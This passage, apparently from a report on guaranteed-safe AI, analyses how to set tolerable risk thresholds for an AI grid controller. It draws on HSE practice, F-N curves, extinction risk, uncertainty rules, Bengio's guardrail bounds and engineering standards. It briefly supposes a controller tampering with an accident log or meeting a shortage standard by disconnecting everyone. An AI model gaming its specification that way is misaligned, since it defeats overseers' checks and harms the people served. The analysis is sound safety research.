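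What the limits allow also depends on whose risk the regulator measures. Suppose the controller's decisions cause one expected death a year, always among the 2,000 equipment users. Averaged over a million residents, the risk is one in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable range. For an equipment user it is 1 in 2,000, five times the public limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in each exposed group, such as someone who lives at a fixed distance from a chemical plant. Under that practice, the limit would allow 0.2 expected deaths a year among equipment users. But if every resident faced a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the controller could cause 100 expected deaths a year without exceeding anyone's individual limit.

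HSE does not treat its figures as decisive. The yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE pursued landlords who skipped safety checks because they were endangering tenants to save a little money. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historical risk was low. A controller that met every numerical limit could provoke a similar reaction if the people it killed were always the poorest.

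### Many deaths at once

A limit on each person's risk makes no distinction between people who die one at a time and people who die together. Engineers show the difference with an F-N curve. F is the number of times a year, on average, that accidents kill N or more people, and the curve plots F against N. A limit often takes this form:

F(N) ≤ k / Nᵃ

The constant k sets how strict the limit is, and a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. Engineers plot the limit on logarithmic scales, where it is a straight line with steepness a.

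HSE's limit for a single industrial site fixes one point on such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the island's residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. Extending the limit to larger accidents requires a choice of slope:

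| Deaths | Permitted frequency if a = 1 | Permitted frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 50 million years |

The shallower line permits accidents that kill 500 to 5,000 people to cause as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 50 to 500, about 0.023 a year in each case. The steeper line permits the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many as the smaller ones. Someone who chooses the steeper line judges 500 deaths in one accident to be worse than 500 deaths in separate accidents. According to Koessler and colleagues, Dutch nuclear regulators use a slope of 2 for this reason.

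That view has some merit, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, including the people who would have looked after the survivors. But each victim loses one life however many others die, and a steep slope can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose the grid has a yearly chance of 1 in 40,000 of a blackout that kills 200 people. That risk is within the limit if a is 1 but over it if a is 2. Removing it would save an average of 0.005 lives a year. If spending the same money on home batteries would save 0.05 lives a year, the company must choose the measure that saves a tenth as many people under the steeper limit. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks whether officials make this mistake more generally, overreacting to improbable but conspicuous disasters and doing too little about voluntary risks.

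In its 2024 call for social scientists, ARIA asked how to find out which risk curves a society would accept, because it wanted to adapt F-N curves for high-stakes AI. An F-N curve for the power grid would be fairly easy to draw, since engineers can model and count deaths from blackouts. It is less clear what N would measure for an AI system that exposed medical records or gradually took over decisions from people.

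The regulator must also specify whose accidents the curve covers. HSE counts everything one company controls at one location as a single activity, so that a company can't meet the limit by dividing a large plant into several small ones on paper. An AI specification would need a similar rule on whether the limit applies to one copy of a system, all copies of it, or everything the developer has released.

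### What the number is counted per

Suppose a specification limits the probability of a violation to 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per decision. A system that makes one decision a second makes 31,536,000 decisions a year, so the limit allows:

31,536,000 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.03 violations a year

If an AI system makes one decision per second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of a violation per decision allows about one violation in 32 years. If the developer runs a thousand copies, the same limit allows about 32 violations a year, or one every 12 days, even though every copy meets its specification. Keeping the total across all thousand copies to one violation in 32 years would require a limit of 10⁻¹² per decision, which is a thousand times stricter. The choice between counting violations per copy and counting them across all copies can therefore matter more than the choice between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹.

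The average is 32 violations a year whether the copies fail independently or together. If they fail independently, a violation occurs every couple of weeks. If they share a flaw that the same rare event triggers in all of them, there might be three decades without a violation and then a thousand in one second. This second pattern is a serious possibility because copies of an AI system usually run the same software. An F-N curve can distinguish between the two patterns, but a limit on the average number of violations can't.

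Industries choose different units. Aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Each unit protects against something different:

- A limit per hour of use keeps each journey equally safe but lets total deaths grow with traffic.
- A yearly limit for a whole region caps the total, but somebody then has to divide the allowance among operators, and a newcomer may find nothing left.
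- A limit per person protects whoever is most exposed, but an operator can meet it by spreading the same harm among more people.

HSE describes an employer who keeps each worker's risk low by repeatedly dismissing workers and hiring new ones, so that nobody is exposed for long. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person who stays in the job for a fixed time. Rotating power cuts among districts would similarly lower the highest individual risk without necessarily saving any lives. Many people would still prefer rotation because it is fairer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an improvement in safety.

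Koessler and colleagues note that a limit covering only some of the ways a system could cause harm should be stricter than one covering them all, because it governs a smaller part of the total. The period a limit covers also matters. A 12-month limit would suit a company's business cycle, but a terrorist who used an AI system to develop a biological weapon might take several years, and the deaths would fall outside the period.

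### Extinction

Limits on individual risk and limits on group risk differ most when everybody could die at once. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the top of HSE's broadly acceptable region. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people die each year. If everyone can only die together, each person's risk is the same and in almost every year nobody dies, but humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of dying out within 10,000 years.

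Extending an F-N line does not produce a usable answer because the result depends so heavily on the slope, which people chose with chemical plants in mind. From the Canvey Island point, a slope of 1 would allow an accident that killed 8 billion people once in 800 billion years. A slope of 2 would allow one about once in 10²⁰ years, which is 160 million times stricter. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam.

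We also can't learn a tolerable rate of extinction from experience. However high the risk used to be, people will find no past human extinctions, because an extinction would have left no one to look. Starr's method needs a record of what society has tolerated, but society can't take corrective steps after extinction.

There is at least one precedent for setting a limit anyway. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who said he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. With the world's population at the time, that limit corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos,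 later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities, so he and Compton disagreed on whether there was a probability to compare with the limit.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged AI companies in 2025 to make a similar calculation before releasing very powerful systems. Later that year, Stuart Russell proposed a stricter limit. He asked the companies to prove that the risk of losing control of AI is at most one in a hundred million a year, and compared this with the requirements for nuclear reactors. The comparison helps show how far the companies are from ordinary engineering practice, but it does not fully justify the limit, because a reactor accident leaves most of the world alive. If losing control killed everyone, Russell's limit would still allow 80 expected deaths a year.

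The economist Charles Jones reached far higher figures by weighing extinction against economic growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of the model, society should keep using a risky AI technology as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts with v at 6 and considers growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to consumption, so v rises, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If the value of extra consumption falls off slowly (logarithmic utility), that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is about one in three. If it falls off faster, so that a standard measure of the decline is 2 instead of 1, society should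 stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which value is right, so the model is more useful for showing what a threshold depends on than for setting one.

Another objection is that these sums leave out most of what extinction would destroy. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that killed 99 per cent of people and one that killed everyone would be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Anyone who accepts this needs to set the tolerable probability of extinction much lower than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

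Some people would refuse to set any threshold. HSE says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". That is a reasonable ground for banning a technology that people can do without, but it fails as a rule for a verifier in the same way as other zero limits do.

### What AI companies have committed themselves to

The companies that build the most capable AI systems seldom state an acceptable probability of harm. They mostly use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a system has a certain ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that an ability is only a proxy for risk. The risk also depends on how many malicious people have access to the system and how well society has prepared for them.

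If the tolerable risk were stated directly, companies could use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would be less likely to guard heavily against one while neglecting a greater danger from the other. Fixing the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to see its results first and then decide they were acceptable. Regulators could let developers find the cheapest way to meet the limit, instead of prescribing safeguards that might soon be obsolete.

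The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty would make easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies use them mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds.

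Guaranteed-safe AI cannot follow that advice as it stands, because a verifier either accepts a policy or rejects it. Its supporters could reply that a proof replaces the doubtful estimate. This is a good reply for a power grid, where engineers have measured how often lines and batteries fail, but a much weaker one for the chance that a chatbot helps a terrorist succeed. A world model that covered terrorists would need the same guesses about their numbers and skill that make today's estimates unreliable, and the proof would depend on those guesses.

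Companies must also choose a baseline for measuring risk. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues favour limiting how much a system increases the risk. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if companies may assume that their competitors will release equally dangerous systems, each can conclude that its own system adds almost no risk, and all of them can act recklessly.

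*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. The overall scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell when a company had exceeded its own limit.

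The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company could be more careful in practice. The criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. Even so, a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it has not stated one. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance at least lets outsiders question the level and notice if the company later relaxes it.

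In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those four industries, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limits where they can, since most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are neither the companies' customers nor their shareholders.

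Lawmakers have so far asked companies to explain their own risk limits rather than setting limits for them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, but signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based at least on what their models can do, and justify which risks they consider acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin and may not go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable.

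California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise little, since a policy that mentions only "severe" risks is much harder to violate than one that names a probability. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic, which had the highest score in the assessment, did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

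## Deciding how cautious to be when the probabilities are uncertain

A risk threshold is easy to apply when everyone agrees on the probability of harm. If engineers have several models that give different probabilities, someone must also decide which one to compare with the threshold, and that decision can matter more than where the threshold is set.

### Three models of one plan

Suppose the grid company wants to route power through a group of old substations. Relays there should disconnect a line when something goes wrong, but nobody has tested them all under heavy load. The engineers consider three models and give each a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they believe it:

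| Model | Credence | Probability of harm | Credence × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound relays | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Slow relays | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Faulty relays | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A verifier could apply any of these rules, where m is a model, P(m) its credence and c a cutoff:

Average: Σ P(m) × P(H | m) ≤ ε
Worst case: P(H | m) ≤ ε, for every m
Worst plausible case: P(H | m) ≤ ε, for every m with P(m) ≥ c

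The average is the sum of the last column, about 0.006. The worst case is 0.5. With a cutoff of 5 per cent, the worst plausible case is 0.01, because the cutoff excludes the faulty relays. If the limit is 0.008, the plan passes under the average rule but fails under the other two.

All three rules depend on numbers that are hard to defend. Five-sixths of the average comes from the model the engineers consider least likely. If they raised its credence from 1 to 2 per cent, the average would rise to 0.011 and the plan would fail, yet few people could say which credence is right. The worst case needs no credences, but it depends entirely on which models are on the list. An engineer who removed the faulty-relay model would lower the worst case from 0.5 to 0.01.

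The cutoff doesn't always produce the compromise it is meant to. A cutoff of 10 per cent leaves only the sound relays and gives 0.0001, which is far more lenient than the average. The result also depends on how the engineers divide up the possibilities. If they split the slow relays into three versions with a credence of 3 per cent each, all three fall below the 5 per cent cutoff and the plan passes, although nobody has learned anything new about the relays.

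Caution about one action can also mean accepting a greater risk from another. Suppose that without the new route the probability of harm is 0.02 on all three models. A company that compares worst cases will reject the route, because its worst-case probability of harm is 0.5. But by the company's own engineers' credences, rejecting the route more than triples the probability of harm.

### Doubts without probabilities

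In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. Worst-case rules are meant for the latter, now called Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people treat the two differently. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests they think it is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a wish to avoid unknown odds would explain them.

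ARIA's programme aims for a modelling language that can handle risks both with and without known probabilities. According to Dalrymple's revised thesis, this is necessary because some sets of possibilities have no probabilities attached, nor even a natural way to treat them all as equally likely. On the electricity grid, for example, engineers can count how often batteries fail, but they have no comparable record from which to estimate next year's cyberattacks. Ammann keeps the aim of handling both kinds of risk.

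*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) shows the problem with forcing a probability onto such doubts. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls downstairs and breaks either one of them, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. It can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check, which has its own downside. If the robot treats the two possibilities as equally likely, it should check. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that ten are broken, it should go back, and if it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that only one is, it should carry on. But a robot with no idea how far it fell has no reason to prefer any of these probabilities.

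A plain list of models has the opposite fault, because it makes poor use of evidence. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 990 cupcakes are intact. The model in which ten are broken now requires all of the last ten to be broken, but it stays on the list and a worst-case rule treats it the same as before. Epstein and Schneider had earlier proposed dropping models once their relative likelihood falls to a set threshold, but Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

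Their own remedy, which Dalrymple's revised thesis cites beside its sample specification, is minimax weighted expected regret. To score an action, one calculates its expected regret (its shortfall from the best action in hindsight) under each model and multiplies it by that model's weight, which is 1 for the model that fits the evidence best and lower for the others. The action's score is the largest product, and the rule picks the action with the lowest score. Before the robot has any evidence, both models have a weight of 1. Checking scores 4,999 and the other two actions score 10,000, so the robot should check. Once it learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight of the ten-broken model falls to about 0.39. Carrying on then scores about 3,900, so the robot should carry on. The rule moves from worst-case reasoning towards ordinary averaging as evidence builds up. Its drawback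 is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. If the robot could also take a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, then even without evidence carrying on would beat checking, although the gamble itself would come last or equal last. Whoever lists the options can therefore affect the result, unless the specification fixes in advance which options are used to measure regret. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows for such a separate list.

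### A bound on the true probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues consider whether a guardrail should use average or worst-case estimates of harm. The guardrail checks every action before it runs and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm depends on the true theory of the world, which nobody knows. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. If the guardrail averages the members' estimates, the other members can outweigh the correct one. The most pessimistic member's estimate is never lower than the correct member's, so a guardrail that uses it is safe, as long as someone first excludes members with implausible theories.

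Their main result puts this into a formula:

P(H | x, true theory) ≤ the highest P(H | x, i) among the credible theories i

Here x is the proposed action and its context. To find the credible theories, one ranks them all by their credence after the observations so far. Theory i counts as credible if:

P(i) ≥ α × (P(i) + the credences of all theories ranked above i)

The caution parameter, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value admits more theories. For the relays, an α of 0.05 admits the sound and slow models and gives a bound of 0.01. Lowering α to 0.01 also admits the faulty-relay model and raises the bound to 0.5.

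The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for all actions at all times, provided that:

α < δ × the credence of the true theory before any observations

This condition is hard to meet. If α is 0.05, then even if the true theory started with a credence of one-half, δ would have to be above 0.1, so the company's confidence in the bound would have to be below 90 per cent. If the true theory started at one in 1,000 and a regulator demanded 99 per cent confidence, α would have to be below one in 100,000. Nobody can check that α is low enough, because that depends on the starting credence of a theory that nobody has yet identified.

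The true theory must also be on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong if it isn't. In their example, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any credence say that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. However many times the coin is tossed, credence keeps swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

They also prove a simpler bound for observations that are independent draws from one unchanging source. The bound comes from multiplying each theory's credence by the probability of harm under that theory, then picking the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the chosen theory. In the relay example, the theory that the relays are faulty has the largest product, so this rule would block the plan. But the theorem doesn't establish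 how many observations are enough, and the observations aren't independent when a controller's own actions change what it observes.

A strong argument for using the worst plausible case is that it can protect against harm even when no evidence can distinguish between the theories. For example, one theory might define harm as what happens to people, and another as whatever the accident log records. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same entries, so their relative credence never changes. With a low enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the log if the theory about people counts tampering as harmful. A guardrail that averages over the theories might allow that attempt if the theory about the log happened to start with most of the credence.

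### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a simple decision problem named after slot machines. An AI agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 turns. Each arm has some of ten features, and the agent must learn from its rewards which features produce them. At the start, it treats all 1,024 possible combinations as equally likely. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The researchers meant this to resemble a business in which profit conflicts with safety.

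Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a limit. In 10,000 games per setting, guardrails with α near 0 rejected almost every arm, so the agent seldom died but earned little, even when the limit was lenient. With α near 1, they rejected few arms and the agent died often. The extra risk raised earnings up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1, many games ended so early that earnings began to fall. With a high α, the guardrails usually underestimated the explosion probability of arms whose true probability was one-half.

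A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no deaths under a strict limit and many under a lenient one. With α in the middle of its range, the worst-plausible-case guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either rule, since lowering the limit made the averaging guardrail safe too. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because taking 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

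The condition on α also shows how much a real guarantee would have restricted the agent. Each possibility started with a credence of 1 in 1,024, so 90 per cent confidence in the bound requires an α below about 1 in 10,000. That is close to the values at which the agent could hardly do anything. In practice the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but a company that relied on this would again be relying on tests rather than proof.

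Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists overcaution as the first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. The paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. Bengio adds that more computing power would bring the estimated credences closer to the correct ones, so this kind of safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. More computing power would not, however, determine how low α should be.

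### Later guardrails

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a longer proposal by Bengio and others, applies worst-case reasoning to how the specification is interpreted. The guardrail should block an action if it is too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation. If "endangering residents" could plausibly cover spoiled insulin, the grid controller would also have to keep the risk of insulin spoiling below the limit.

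The next version went back to averaging. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that only estimates probabilities, with a separate guardrail that releases or withholds each answer. The estimate of harm is averaged over theories and interpretations, and a safety margin allows for errors in it. An alarming interpretation with a credence of 1 per cent raises the estimate slightly, whereas the 2025 rule would block the action if that interpretation counted as plausible.

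This guardrail limits how much an answer may raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. For rare harms, this is in effect a limit on the relative increase in probability. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent but release one that raised it from 10 to 15 per cent, even though the second increase adds 50 times as much risk. A separate limit covers the system's whole period of use, but it is also in log-odds.

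The theory assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and leaves cases where silence is dangerous for separate analysis. This assumption suits a chatbot, which can usually decline to answer with little loss, so a worst-case rule is also practical there. It doesn't suit a system controlling a power grid in a storm, where both acting and waiting can kill people. In such cases, comparing average risks is easier to defend, perhaps with a worst-case check reserved for failures that could black out the whole region.

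Other recent work applies worst-case rules to AI agents that use software tools. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier that lets an agent act, for example by restarting a service, only if the action looks beneficial under every candidate model of cause and effect. If the true model is among them, the probability that an action is both permitted and harmful is at most a chosen figure. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) proves a similar bound that allows for the chance of having discarded the true model. Both papers warn that the bound does not limit the probability of harm among permitted actions. If the chosen figure is 5 per cent and the verifier permits 100 of 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of those 100 could be harmful without exceeding the bound, so a regulator who read "5 per cent" as the risk of each permitted action could underestimate that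 risk by a factor of ten.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers were already having a version of this debate in 1953, when Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before the first nuclear test. Pearl Buck answered that question six years later in her article about Compton. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

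For a verifier, the argument has a simple mathematical form. Let L be the loss from permitting a harmful action and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability of harm, permitting has the lower expected loss when:

p < B / (B + L)

A limit of 0.008 is right if a harmful action is 124 times as bad as a needless block. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit should be about 0.001, and the plan for the old substations exceeds that even when judged by the average estimate of the probability of harm.

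The same judgment determines how long to go on testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many harmless responses in a row it takes to shift the odds in an AI system's favour. If the harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, 138 harmless responses double the odds of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so for a rate of one in a million the figures would be about 1.4 million and 4.6 million. The calculation doesn't establish whether doubling the odds is enough for a company to stop testing.

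The classical statistical theory of Neyman and Pearson gives priority to avoiding one of the two kinds of mistake, while Bayesian theory treats the losses from both symmetrically (*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, 2025). A specification with a fixed limit resembles the classical theory because it caps the probability of wrongly permitting harm, regardless of how much would be lost by needlessly blocking an action.

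In "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's argument. He said that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Someone who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it will go to children or to animals, so no single standard of evidence could suit every use. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept that the figure is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in a hypothesis is different from accepting a hypothesis about that degree.

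A grid controller has to permit or block an action every five minutes, and no one reads a report of the probabilities first. Someone must therefore decide in advance how the probabilities will determine its actions. Jeffrey's reply doesn't remove that need, but it does show that the people who estimate the probabilities need not set the limit. The engineers could give a regulator their whole table of relay models and let it choose both the limit and the rule for combining the models. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues build this division into software, where a predictor only estimates probabilities and a guardrail applies an overall limit they call "normatively specified". A regulator could then tighten the limit without anyone changing an estimate.

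But the division is never complete, because judgments about which mistakes matter also affect the estimates. Heather Douglas showed this in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) with studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Scientists who classify every borderline slide as a tumour are less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. An engineer faces the same choice when a relay's log is ambiguous. Counting the entry as a failure raises the credence in the faulty-relay model, and a rise of one percentage point is enough to block the plan.

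Even the 2026 predictor requires its developers to decide what counts as harm before it estimates any probabilities. They must give questions about harm a minimum share of its training so that it is accurate where a mistake would be dangerous.

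## Taking limits from existing safety standards and law

Regulators and engineers in other dangerous industries have been choosing limits on harm for decades, so specification writers could borrow one instead of starting afresh. Each limit comes with its own definition of harm and its own exposure unit:

| Industry | What counts as harm | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | A system failure that would kill two or more people | 1 in a billion | Flight hour, for each kind of failure |
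| Industrial control, strictest level | A dangerous failure of a safety function that runs continuously | 1 in 100 million | Hour, for each safety function |
| Cars, strictest level | A random hardware fault that defeats a safety goal, such as being able to brake | 1 in 100 million | Hour of operation, for each safety goal |
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
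| Nuclear power, United States | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million | Reactor-year |
| Space launch, United States | Death or serious injury among the public | 0.0001 expected casualties in total, and 1 in a million for any one person | Launch |
| Electricity supply, Great Britain | An hour in which generators cannot meet demand | 3 expected hours | Year |

The airliner limit comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can comply with regulation 25.1309. The launch limits are themselves regulations, listed under *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of US federal rules. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) sets out the levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns.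 Its counterpart for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers average a car's failure rate over its whole working life, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018).

For large nuclear releases, Behrens and Özcan give a limit of one in a million, while Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, gives one in 100,000. American regulators use one in 100,000 for early releases from existing reactors and one in a million as a goal for new designs.

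The airliner limit is numerically 100,000 times lower than the core damage limit, but it applies to each kind of catastrophic failure per flight hour, while the core damage limit applies per reactor per year. If an airliner has 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, and flies 3,000 hours a year, its yearly chance of a catastrophe is 3 in 10,000, which is three times the core damage limit.

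### How the numbers arose

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They reasoned that system faults in the new aircraft should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Analysing every fault to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the allowance equally:

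10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

In JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, the Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated Europe's regulators, admitted that they had assumed the 100 "arbitrarily".

A developer who copied the limit of one in a billion per hour, but forgot that it assumes about 100 ways of failing catastrophically, could get a very different level of safety. If a grid controller had 10,000 ways of causing a fatal blackout, each exactly at the limit, the chance of one would be about 8 per cent a year. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis over congested areas, although the 100 was a guess about large aircraft.

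The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, which is a better justification than the original derivation. But manufacturers also followed many other rules, so the aircraft safety record does not show that a grid controller would be safe if its designers adopted only the figure.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk its neighbours already face of dying in an accident or from cancer. The US limits on core damage and large releases are stand-ins for that goal. Zamalloa-Chion notes that the calculation uses death rates from the 1980s, which nobody has updated. Other countries have set different limits. In Zamalloa-Chion's table, France and Russia limit the chance of a large release to one in ten million a year, a hundred times stricter than Japan's limit.

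Until 2016, the FAA limited expected casualties per launch to 0.00003 for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. It then replaced these limits with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three together. Because the limits apply to each launch separately, they protect people less as launches become more frequent. If a site made 200 launches a year, and each exposed the same neighbour to the maximum individual risk allowed, that person's yearly chance of death or serious injury would be 1 in 5,000. HSE's upper limit for the public, which covers death alone, is 1 in 10,000 a year.

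Britain's limit of three hours of shortage a year came from a cost-benefit calculation. In 2013 the government estimated that a kilowatt of extra generating capacity cost £47 a year, and that each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand cost consumers £17. Extra capacity is worth building until shortages fall to 47/17, or about 2.8 hours a year, which officials rounded to three. North American planners use an older rule, one day in ten years. Some take it to allow one shortage in ten years, however brief, while others take it to allow 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year.

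IEC 61508 gives no figure for tolerable harm. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a dangerous situation arises once a year and a safety function fails at most once in every 200 such situations, so an accident happens at most once in 200 years. Authorities, companies or society must decide whether that is rare enough. Engineers can work out which level of the standard they need only after that decision.

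### The electricity standard as a formal specification

The electricity standard is the closest to the grid controller's job. In ordinary language, generation should fall short of demand for no more than three hours in an average year. As a formula:

E[number of hours t in which S(t) < D(t)] ≤ 3

Each part of the formula leaves something for the specification writer to decide:

| Part | Meaning | Left open |
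|---|---|---|
| S(t) | Power that generators can supply in hour t | Whether power counts if a damaged line stops it from reaching people |
| D(t) | Power that people want in hour t | Whether people whom the controller has cut off still count |
| S(t) < D(t) | There is a shortage | How large the shortage is |
| Number of hours | Total time with a shortage | How to count cuts that last only minutes |
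| E | Average over all the years that could happen | How bad the worst year may be |
| ≤ 3 | The limit | Who loses power first, for how long, and how badly it hurts them |

The standard would not have helped on the first stormy evening. Planners use it to decide how much generating capacity to have, but the storm damaged a power line, so the blackout that the controller was trying to prevent would not have counted under it. To include such blackouts, engineers would have to redefine S(t) as the power that can reach each district.

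D(t) must mean what people would have used if the controller had cut nobody off. If it meant only the demand still connected to the grid, cutting off a district would lower D(t) and the shortage would not be counted. The controller could then meet the standard by disconnecting everybody.

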